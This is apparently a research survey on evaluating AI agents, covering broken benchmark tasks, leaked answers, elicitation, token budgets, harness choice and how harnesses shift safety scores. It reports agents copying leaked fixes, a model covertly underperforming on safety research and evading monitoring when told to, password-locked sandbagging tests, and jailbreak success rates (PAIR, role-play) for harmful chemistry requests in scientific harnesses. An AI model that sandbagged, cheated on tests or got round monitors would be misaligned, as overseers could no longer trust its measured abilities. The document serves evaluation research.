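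Even when evaluators detect cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026) faced this problem when estimating the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting the runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes assumes that it could. Rerunning the tasks with the shortcut blocked, as Dan and colleagues did, would test whether the model can solve them honestly, provided the evaluator finds and blocks every shortcut.

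### Correct answers that fail

One SWE-Bench Pro task asks the agent to make a security scanner list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored as "Sample.app" whose name the scanner can't read, and it accepts only the answer "Sample". The instruction told agents to preserve names exactly and didn't mention removing ".app", so some agents reasonably reported "Sample.app" and failed. No configuration solved the original task. After Dan and colleagues added an instruction to fall back on the application's folder name without ".app", all five systems they tested solved it. The earlier failures therefore weren't evidence that models couldn't write the scanner.

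Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. They counted each task once, under its main defect:

| Defect | Usual effect on the score | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction omits | Too low | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Too low | 10 | 5 |
| Faulty grader or environment | Too low | 228 | 19 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or tests | Too high | 18 | 4 |
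| Tests miss part of the work | Too high | 1 | 33 |
| Other | Unclear | 15 | 6 |

The first three rows contain 403 of the 480 tasks, but the number of correct solutions that failed may be far lower. For 223 tasks, the team changed only the files used in grading, often to stop the grader from running tests for the whole project. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a separate audit that estimated about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark.

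Some grading faults are unrelated to the agent's work. One test needed a program called SoftHSM, which the environment lacked. The test software skipped the test, and the grader recorded the skip as a failure. On other tasks, the grader started up to 128 parallel processes to run a small file of tests, then crashed and reported that no tests had run.

An agent that copies the developers' leaked solution also copies any details the instructions leave out, so it passes tests that an independent solution might fail. If an evaluator blocks the leak without repairing the instructions, the agent may fail because of the missing details, which looks like a lack of ability. Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub before they had finished repairing the instructions, so missing details may explain some of the 114 lost tasks.

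Other benchmarks have similar faults. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including 12 affected by changes in outside software or websites after the benchmark's release. Pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to over 50%, and some agents' total scores changed by as much as 12 points. The two weakest of the 19 agents they tested scored lower after the repairs. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, and weak agents rarely produce correct solutions that a faulty test could reject.

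Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reexamined 150 runs scored as failures, all by agents that operate websites and desktop software. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) wrong. In 16 of these runs the agent had completed the task, and in the other 7 the task was broken. One task involved the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery. The team examined only failures, so these figures can't show how many passes were wrong.

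Using a language model as the grader adds another source of error. *Veritas* (2026) tested the grader of the MCP-Atlas benchmark on 500 tasks. The grader changed its verdict on 72 tasks when given the same input again, and it rejected correct answers that were worded differently on 47.

### Whether finding the answer counts as competence

An agent needs some ability to find a published fix, recognize it and apply it. Whether a score should include this ability depends on what the agent will have access to in deployment. NIST treats an answer as contaminated if the agent got it from information beyond what the evaluator intended and what a realistic setting would offer. A new bug has no existing fix to copy, so a score based on copied fixes will overstate how well the agent would do on one.

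In other jobs, the answer already exists. A company that runs an old version of a program may want a fix that the developers have already published, so it makes sense to look for it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that found a fix in a project's history and points out that a developer with the same task would have looked there too.

A test with web access represents deployment only if the web contains answers to the deployed agent's tasks about as often as it did to the test tasks. Evaluators therefore need to remove the answers, but removing the whole web is crude because it also stops agents from installing software and reading documentation. NIST runs its coding tests offline but allows software installation and a list of approved websites in its hacking tests. On CVE-Bench, where agents must exploit a known software flaw,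 NIST used to ban looking up any further information. It now lets agents download the program's source code, as human researchers often do, but still bans looking up analyses of the flaw. Tasks from private projects can avoid much of this difficulty, which is one reason Jain prefers them.

Looking up the answer when the instructions forbid it is evidence about an agent's propensities, even if the eventual user would have allowed the search. Without such a rule, "cheating" is a harsh word for the search, but the score may still poorly predict performance on new problems.

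### A procedure for checking the environment

An evaluator can check for both kinds of error in five steps.

1. **List the resources.** The list should include the web, project history, files from earlier runs, installed software, feedback from the grader and anything other agents have left behind. For each item, the evaluator records whether the deployed agent will have it, and whether it will contain answers to the same extent.

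2. **Remove them one at a time.** Everything else should stay the same. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) does this by deleting only the project history that came after the task's starting point, leaving the current files identical. The evaluator also needs a run with every doubtful resource removed. If the web and the project history both contain the fix, removing either one alone may change nothing, and each would wrongly appear harmless. A technical block is safer than an instruction. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) disabled the search tool and told agents not to use the internet, because full isolation would have stopped them from installing software, but this depends partly on the model's obedience. Cursor instead allowed connections only to approved software sources.

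3. **Regrade the work in a fresh copy.** The evaluator should first confirm that a known-correct solution passes and an empty one fails, as Dan and colleagues did for all 642 tasks they kept. The grader may need network access even when the agent doesn't, since 32 of those tasks download software during testing. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) has a useful design for this problem: it grades the same patches with the grader's network blocked, then again with the missing components supplied. A patch that fails only the first time was probably missing software.

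4. **Read the transcripts of passes and failures.** For passes, Nadgir and colleagues check whether the agent did the intended work or read the answer from an existing file. For failures, they check whether it reached a correct answer that the grader rejected. Language models can do the first reading, and NIST found them more reliable when they had the intended solution for comparison. Transcripts can also reveal problems outside the environment. When AISI analyzed 6,390 transcripts from hacking tasks, it found that one model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by submitting an apology where the answer should go.

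5. **Report both scores.** Each score needs a list of the resources the agent had, along with the number of tasks that changed from pass to fail and from fail to pass. As with comparisons of harnesses, reruns of the unchanged configuration show how many changes to expect from chance. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, the report would give 87.1% with the web and project history available and 73.0% with both restricted. A company whose problems mostly have published solutions should look at the first figure, and one that writes new software should look at the second.

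## Finding the most a model can do

Once an evaluator has blocked leaked answers and repaired faulty tests, a success shows that the model can do the task in at least one configuration. A model that fails might still succeed with a different prompt, harness or budget. Claude Opus 5, for example, failed 44 of 63 Terminal-Bench tasks in PI but only 27 in OpenHands.

Luck further weakens the evidence from failures. A model that succeeds in 45% of its attempts at a task will fail five times in a row about 5% of the time. Even after 20 straight failures, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

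An attacker can choose the configuration and may need to succeed only once. Evaluators of dangerous abilities therefore use elicitation, a deliberate search for the conditions in which a model performs best. METR (2024) adds in its elicitation guidelines that this search makes it harder for a developer to game a test by adjusting a model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability.

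### AISI's elicitation procedure

The AI Security Institute has a checklist for elicitation experiments. Its researchers choose a baseline configuration for comparison, decide what kind of analysis to do, and run a small pilot study.

Evaluators also need separate tasks for tuning and testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three groups with no tasks in common, and refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for details. An evaluator with 100 tasks might use 3 for exploration, 72 for tuning and 25 for the final test.

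On the exploratory tasks, the evaluator reads the transcripts closely for glaring faults. Results far below the developer's published scores may mean the company hosting the model has set it up badly.

The evaluator does most of the search on the tuning tasks. They can prompt the model to plan or to break the task into parts, give it a command line or internet access, or put it in a harness that makes it revise its work. They can also generate several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticize one another. AISI's researchers report both the changes that helped and those that didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. When the search ends, the evaluator runs the chosen configuration on the final tasks, which nobody should have looked at during tuning.

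The separation matters because the best result of a search is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts on 50 tasks, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each task with any of them. The best prompt will typically score about 63% on those tasks but about 50% on new ones. A configuration fitted too closely to the tuning tasks can also do worse on new tasks than a simpler one, which would hide some of the model's ability. METR's guidelines recommend also testing a less closely fitted agent when there is reason to suspect such overfitting.

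But a small final test is imprecise. If the model solves about half of 25 tasks, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly 20 percentage points to either side. The International Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the number of tuning tasks usually matters more than their share of the total.

Evaluators also have to decide which failures to repair. METR's guidelines call a failure spurious if it has an easy repair that would work on almost any task. For example, the harness may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. The evaluator should correct for such failures even in the final test, either by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. Rerunning gives better evidence, because a model that refuses a task might also be unable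 to do it.

Other failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, have no obvious repair. The evaluator tries to reduce these during tuning but leaves them uncorrected in the final test. Some repairs would help on one task and hurt on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere. In such cases, METR lets the evaluator either correct the failure in the final test or try to fix it during tuning and accept whatever remains. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

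In 2023, researchers proposed measuring these improvements as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would need to increase training compute to get the same improvement. AISI mentions a range of five to twenty times. Such estimates are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since built much of this planning and tool use into training.

### How much a larger token budget adds

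The simplest way to elicit more from an agent is to let it run longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect by giving agents very large token budgets and recording when each run first reached its best score. If run *i* reaches its best score *s*_i after *κ*_i tokens, the average score at a budget of *t* tokens is

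*S*(*t*) = (1/*N*) Σ *s*_i · 1(*κ*_i ≤ *t*),

where *N* is the number of runs and the last factor is 1 if the run has reached its best score by then and 0 otherwise. A single set of long runs thus gives an estimate for every smaller budget, provided the agent would have worked the same way with less to spend.

The largest effects are in hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, such as finding a hidden string of characters, only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the percentage refers to the 71 such tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' paper, it is about six tasks.

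Larger token budgets also raise estimates of the time horizon. METR usually measures the horizon at a 50% success rate, but AISI's figures here use a stricter 80%. At the frontier, the estimated horizon on the narrow cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rises from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the past year, progress looks about 60% faster with the larger budget.

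A fixed budget has this effect because tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could do in a minute, and millions for an hour-long task. A low limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

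Outside hacking, the results vary. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five other benchmarks, using one simple harness that summarized earlier work when the context window filled up. The table gives the average gain from raising the highest budget commonly used on each benchmark to the one they tested:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
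| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Budget also matters on the two coding benchmarks, where the gains are small because evaluators already use large budgets. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on coding tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. Terminal-Bench scores were also still rising at the limit. They gained 1.3 points between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, a rate equivalent to about 9 points for a tenfold increase. On HealthBench, scores had leveled off by 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. The FrontierMath figure is imprecise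 because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

AISI proposes that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. This fits the difference between hacking and health questions, but AISI still lists it as an open question. Humanity's Last Exam is a partial exception. The models had no tools for checking their answers, yet they gained 8.3 points without feedback. They gained 15.5 points when the researchers told them whether each answer was correct, so feedback did help.

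These scores also give the model credit if any of its submissions, up to 999 per run, is correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench. Crediting any success is reasonable for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked, but less so for medical questions, because a patient who receives several different answers can't tell which one to trust.

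A single long run is affordable. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of 107 tasks would cost $5,350. The expense grows when an evaluator repeats this for many harnesses and prompts, or keeps raising the token budget. Each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further improvement of the same size costs more.

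Cheaper runs can replace only some of this work. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models with 20 runs limited to 1 million tokens each. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model could solve, and evaluators of dangerous abilities particularly need to know this.

### When a better harness makes little difference

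In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding harnesses get more out of a model than the simple ones evaluators use. Many people expect them to, since companies have put so much work into them. METR measured time horizons on its own tasks, comparing Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, METR's more elaborate harness. Before each action in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals.

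METR repeatedly resampled its results and recalculated the time horizons to see whether chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, so the data don't favor either harness, but this doesn't show how large a difference the test could have missed. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so that comparison leans toward Triframe. Neither difference is statistically significant.

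METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens too soon. Raising its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary time horizon. This fits the small gains that McFadyen and colleagues found on coding tasks when the budget was already large, though it may seem to contradict AISI's hacking results. METR did not repeat the check for Codex.

The commercial harnesses may have had little advantage because their makers designed them to work with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user. Claude in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the last step, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Preliminary results also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, METR compared each commercial harness with the better of its own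 two harnesses for that model.

The much larger differences that Li and colleagues found came mostly from faults that affected particular models, such as commands that hung without returning an error. METR removed some such faults before comparing scores. It made the commercial harnesses retry requests that timed out and show the agent how many tokens it had left. It also inspected tasks on which those harnesses did much worse than its own, and rescored correct answers that had been marked wrong because of stray spaces or line breaks. Once a harness returns errors, manages long conversations and lets the agent continue, further refinements may add little for a capable model. But an evaluator can't assume that a new model will work well with an old harness, so it is worth trying at least one very different harness.

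### Training a model inside a harness

Prompts and tools leave the model unchanged, but an evaluator can also train it further. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, took a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained a separate copy in each of four harnesses. Every copy practiced on the same 293 programming tasks. It attempted each task 16 times, and the training made the choices from its more successful attempts more likely. The researchers then tested each copy on SWE-bench Verified in the harness where it had trained:

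| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 points |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 points |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
| PI | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 points |

The untrained model solved only 3.8% of the tasks in Codex but about 34% in Qwen Code and PI, so its Codex score was a poor measure of its programming ability. Xu and colleagues suggest that Codex's tools were unfamiliar to it. In Qwen Code, which is made by the model's developer, training added only 0.6 points. Most of the 22.6-point gain in Codex therefore probably came from learning to use the harness rather than to program. The researchers could have checked this by testing the Codex-trained copy in the other harnesses, but they tested each copy only in the harness it was trained in.

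In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recordings of attempts from four harnesses and also tested it in an unfamiliar fifth. Two versions of the training raised the average score in the four harnesses by 0.48 and 0.77 points. In the fifth, scores changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points, and neither change was statistically significant. The choice of harness mattered far more than the training. Averaged over the model versions, success rates ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands.

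These smaller gains don't contradict Xu and colleagues' results, because Le and colleagues mostly replayed a fixed set of recordings instead of letting the model make new attempts as it learned, and their starting model had already trained on examples. Still, Le and colleagues' results show that practicing in several harnesses doesn't guarantee improvement in another.

Training can make a model worse outside the harness in which it learned. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on household tasks in a text-based game, using a harness that gave only a one-line description of each tool. They then renamed the tools and merged 13 of them into 5 without changing what the agent could do. With the new tools, the model's success rate was 13.5% before this training and 2.7% after it. In a related experiment with another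 training method, 81% of the trained model's tool calls were invalid, often because it invented plausible commands such as "GoTo".

A model trained with the second method in a more informative harness did better after the tools changed. Its harness explained the tools in detail and listed the valid ones at each step. After the change, about 96% of its calls had a valid form, and its success rate fell from 86.9% to 69.6%. But the list of valid tools came directly from the game's simulator, and an agent working on real software may not have such a list.

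These experiments suggest that a model's ability can't be cleanly separated from its harness, because training partly adapts the model to particular tools, much as the MIT walking robot's controller adapted to its own body. Even a minimal harness favors models that have practiced with something similar. An evaluator looking for the most a model can do should therefore include the harnesses the model's developer probably used in training, though a developer's own harness is not always best.

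Whether to retrain the model before testing depends on who might misuse it. If its weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can train it in a harness of their choice, so testing it without training could greatly underestimate what it can do. Someone who can reach the model only through a company's service may be unable to train it, but this protection lasts only while the weights stay secret. METR recommends at least basic training in following instructions and using tools before testing.

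### Models that don't try

Evaluators trying to elicit a model's best performance usually assume that the model is trying to do the task. They can see an open refusal in the transcript, but poor work that looks like an honest attempt is much harder to recognize.

OpenAI described a case of this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research, without saying it was holding back. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had essentially no gap.

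Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The results show that a low score and a clean monitoring record are not enough to rule out hidden hacking ability, though they don't show that Astra hides such ability without being told to.

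METR suggests testing an elicitation procedure against this problem with a "password-locked" model, which is trained to perform well only if the prompt contains a password. Evaluators without the password then try to recover the hidden ability. Success would show that the procedure works on this artificial kind of concealment, though a model that came to hide its ability without researchers deliberately training it to might respond differently.

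Comparing a new model with older ones can also help. METR considers it a warning sign if the new model is noticeably worse than its predecessors at basic skills such as following instructions and using tools. A decline on individual tasks is weaker evidence, because AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

### When to stop, and what to claim

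If the model does something dangerous enough to require safeguards, the evaluator can stop searching, because later failures would not change the fact that the model can do it. Deciding when to stop after a series of failures is harder.

METR's guidelines let evaluators stop tuning once they have fixed all spurious failures and worked on every major type of failure. They may also stop after working on the five most important causes if new types of failure keep appearing. This is a sensible limit on effort, but the new failures may be easy to fix, so stopping there is not evidence that the model can do no better.

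For token budgets, McFadyen and colleagues calculate how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, *B*:

*g* = [*S*(*B*) − *S*(*B*/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

They describe growth as weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. At that threshold, the last doubling adds only 0.3 points, or one or two successes in 500 runs, so chance could easily put the result on either side. A score can also level off because the harness limits the number of turns or handles long conversations badly. The evaluator should check for these causes before concluding that more tokens won't help.

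Another option, suggested by AISI and the security company Irregular, is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Cost per success falls as a larger budget allows the first successes, then rises when most of the extra money goes to hopeless runs. That budget suits a criminal who wants a profit better than a government willing to pay far more for one success.

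AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes software that determines when to stop repeating a test. It stops when the estimated success rate is precise enough or is no longer changing, but it requires more data when the rate is below 1%, since even one success may matter. In AISI's trials, the software cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. It can't show whether a different harness would do better.

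No single rule covers every part of the search, but an evaluator could combine them and stop when all of the following are true:

- The tuning runs contain no failure with a known easy repair.
- The last doubling of the budget, and the last few substantial changes to the harness or prompt, improved the tuning score by less than an amount chosen in advance.
- There are enough repeated runs to exclude a success rate that would matter.
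- A second team, with full access to the earlier work, has tried for a fixed time and made no large improvement.

An evaluator who runs out of time or money first can still publish the best score, but only as a minimum.

Even a completed search supports an upper limit only on what certain users can get a model to do. According to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, whether the limit holds depends mainly on whether the testers are more capable than the people they stand in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors may have more people and skill than all the lone terrorists likely to try, but it can't match the whole open-source community. Those terrorists could also use the methods the community publishes, so the testers have to keep up with those methods.

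METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. Using invented numbers, an honest claim might read:

> In the best configuration we found, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the model solved 4 of 25 unseen tasks at least once in five attempts. On the tuning tasks, doubling the budget from 25 million to 50 million tokens did not measurably improve results. A second team worked for two weeks without finding a large improvement, and we know of no easy way to get one. We did not retrain the model, and we cannot rule out that it held back. We do not expect people with less skill, time and money than our team to do much better on similar tasks using methods that were public in December 2026.

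The date is necessary because a better harness or cheaper tokens could make the claim false without any change to the model.

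## What happens to safety scores when the harness changes

Safety tests mostly measure a model's propensities rather than its best performance. They measure how often it gives prejudiced answers, echoes the user's opinions, or helps with harmful requests. Developers usually get these scores by sending the model one question at a time, with only a short set of instructions. Customers may then run the same model in a harness that rewrites the question, adds tools and passes on text written by strangers.

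### Four ways to ask the same question

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) measured how much safety scores change with the harness. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, answered 2,617 questions from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when answering multiple-choice questions about short passages, some of which don't contain the answer. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The sycophancy questions describe a user with strong views and then ask for the model's opinion. A model passes if it picks an answer the user wouldn't. The last set, from XSTest and OR-Bench, has 375 harmless requests that the model should answer and 125 unsafe ones that it should refuse.

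Each model answered questions directly and through three simple harnesses. ReAct, the loop that METR also used, allows up to five steps with a calculator, a notepad and a text search. In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticizes the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it once. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call of the model, known as a worker, and combines the workers' replies into a final answer. Gringras registered the hypotheses before collecting the data and scored 60,112 runs after discarding faulty records, including 2,000 from the wrong version of Gemini.

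The table gives the percentage of safe answers with direct prompting and the change in percentage points in each harness. The benchmark rows compare only questions that have a usable answer both with direct prompting and in the harness.

| | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four benchmarks | 75.9 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |
| BBQ | 90.8 | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5 | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
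| Sycophancy | 33.8 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5 | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

On average, ReAct and the multi-agent harness stayed within 2 points of direct prompting, a margin Gringras had set in advance. Map-reduce scored 7.3 points lower than direct prompting (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

The multi-agent harness has a small average effect because its gains on TruthfulQA and the sycophancy questions offset most of its loss on BBQ. The critic seems to have lowered BBQ scores by making models too cautious rather than more prejudiced. Their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, but when it didn't, they correctly said so slightly more often. A follow-up experiment that kept the number of calls at four and changed only the wording of the review supports this explanation. Mild instructions moved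 BBQ scores by less than 4 points, while aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered them by 2.3 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral Large 2). With the aggressive wording, models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions whose answer was in the passage, up from 9.4%.

Map-reduce's gain on the last benchmark is also weak evidence that it makes models safer. GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of the harmless requests instead of 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused only 83.2% of the unsafe requests instead of 94.4%. Three-quarters of the requests are harmless, so a harness that makes a model refuse fewer requests of both kinds will tend to raise its score.

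### The missing answer options

Most of map-reduce's loss came from two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and BBQ. Gringras recorded the text of each call in a sample of runs and found that the answer options rarely reached the workers. They appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in none of the inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third. One BBQ question offers the answers "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". A worker that receives only a sub-question about the passage isn't told that "Not answerable" is an acceptable reply. The final call includes the original question and its options, but also the workers' answers to a different question. With DeepSeek V3.2, the share of stereotyped answers to questions the passage leaves open rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

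To test this explanation, Gringras gave every worker the options and a note to consider them. The table shows how many of 200 questions from TruthfulQA and BBQ each model answered safely.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
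| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers. The note may have helped too, so the missing options alone may account for somewhat fewer than 103. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rest, because when models reasoned at length about the whole question, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions.

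The fault is also specific to this version of map-reduce. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has a version whose workers also see the original question. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, LangChain's version lost 4 points, while Gringras's lost 28. Real users rarely attach lettered options to their questions, so this loss might never occur in a product. But a splitting step that drops the options could also drop a condition the user cares about, such as "don't contact the customer".

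Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduces map-reduce's average loss from 7.3 points to 5.6.

### Opposite movements on the same questions

The average change on the sycophancy questions was close to zero in map-reduce, but two of the five models with usable data changed a great deal. Opus resisted the user's opinion on 49.0% of the questions when asked directly and on 32.2% in map-reduce, a loss of 16.8 points. Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. The other three models moved by between −4.2 and +3.3 points. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the harness made Opus much more sycophantic.

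Part of Llama's gain may not reflect better judgment. On a question with two options, random guessing would resist the user half the time, so a harness that garbled the question would raise a score of 11% toward 50%. Random guessing can't explain Opus's fall from 49% to 32%, though.

Gringras looked for a cause in the sub-questions, which the model writes itself. Llama's sub-questions repeated the user's political leaning, values or opinions for 26% of the questions, and Opus's did so for 50%. Llama resisted the user's view 36% of the time when its sub-questions left these details out, compared with 12% when they repeated them. For Opus, the figures were 46% and 19%. Splitting may therefore help a model by hiding the user's views from the workers. But the model chose what to repeat, so the questions in the two groups may differ in other ways. Repetition also doesn't explain why Opus did so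 much better with direct prompting, where it always sees the user's views.

The choice of harness accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's individual results, but as with success rates, some effects can still be large. DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score was 47.5 points higher in its best harness than in its worst.

### Multiple choice and written answers

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters on its own. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once by choosing an option and once by writing a reply. Every call included the whole question. Models resisted the user's opinion in 33.7% of the multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of the written ones, a difference of 19.6 points. Written answers also scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ and 5.7 points higher on TruthfulQA, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

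The models' ranking can also change. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic in multiple choice, scoring 57.1% to Opus's 42.1%, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in written answers.

These differences of 5 to 20 points may come from the scoring rather than from the models' behavior. A simple program checked the chosen letter against an answer key, while a language model judged the written replies under separate instructions for each benchmark. If that judge accepts answers the key would mark wrong, scores will rise even if the model behaves the same way. Written scores were lower on MMLU, so the judge probably wasn't lenient about everything, but it could still have been lenient about sycophancy. When a second language model rescored 200 answers from the main study, it agreed with the original scores 90% of the time. Those answers did not come from the experiment on format, so they can't show whether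 scoring caused the differences. Having people score a sample of the written replies without knowing the judge's verdicts would provide better evidence.

Automated scoring can also fail. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring program searched each reply for a single capital letter and mistook the "I" in sentences such as "I can determine that" for an answer. After Gringras fixed this error, the gap between two frameworks fell from 48 points to 15.

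### How far to trust one combined score

Gringras estimated how reliable a single safety score per model would be if it combined all these results, as Hardy and colleagues did for leaderboard rankings. Allowing for changes of both benchmark and harness, he put the reliability at 0.251 out of a possible 1. His figures imply that the models' true scores typically differ from their average by about 2.6 percentage points, while the choice of benchmarks and harnesses typically shifts a model's relative score by about 4.5 points.

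The 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0 to 0.879, so the combined score could be anywhere from useless to very good for comparing models. The interval is so wide mainly because only five models had complete data. The estimate also depends on which data are included, rising to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions and falling to 0 if the excluded data are restored.

These data don't establish whether the combined score is reliable, so nobody can use it to justify releasing a model. Adding benchmarks would probably improve reliability more than adding harnesses, since most of the error comes from models ranking differently on different benchmarks. Gringras estimates that 12 benchmarks and eight harnesses would raise the reliability to about 0.51.

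### Scientific agents and harmful requests

Few of Gringras's questions involve a user who wants to do harm, and none of the harnesses in that study has specialized tools. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, studied both. They gave four GPT models 50 requests for ways to make a chemical more toxic, corrosive or otherwise harmful, first without a harness and then in each of five harnesses built for scientific research.

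They sent each request three times as written and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. They also tried two simple disguises, a scientific role-play and a past-tense version. Lastly, they used an adaptive attack called PAIR, which rewords the request based on the model's earlier replies. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded for two of the models.

| Harness | GPT-5.2, as written | GPT-5.2, PAIR | GPT-5.5, as written | GPT-5.5, PAIR |
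|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 56 | 4 | 2 |
| CACTUS | 4 | 36 | 8 | 60 |
| ChemToolAgent | 20 | 76 | 8 | 60 |
| Biomni | 24 | 76 | 14 | 56 |
| STELLA | 2 | 62 | 4 | 54 |
| DrugAgent | 72 | 58 | 50 | 38 |

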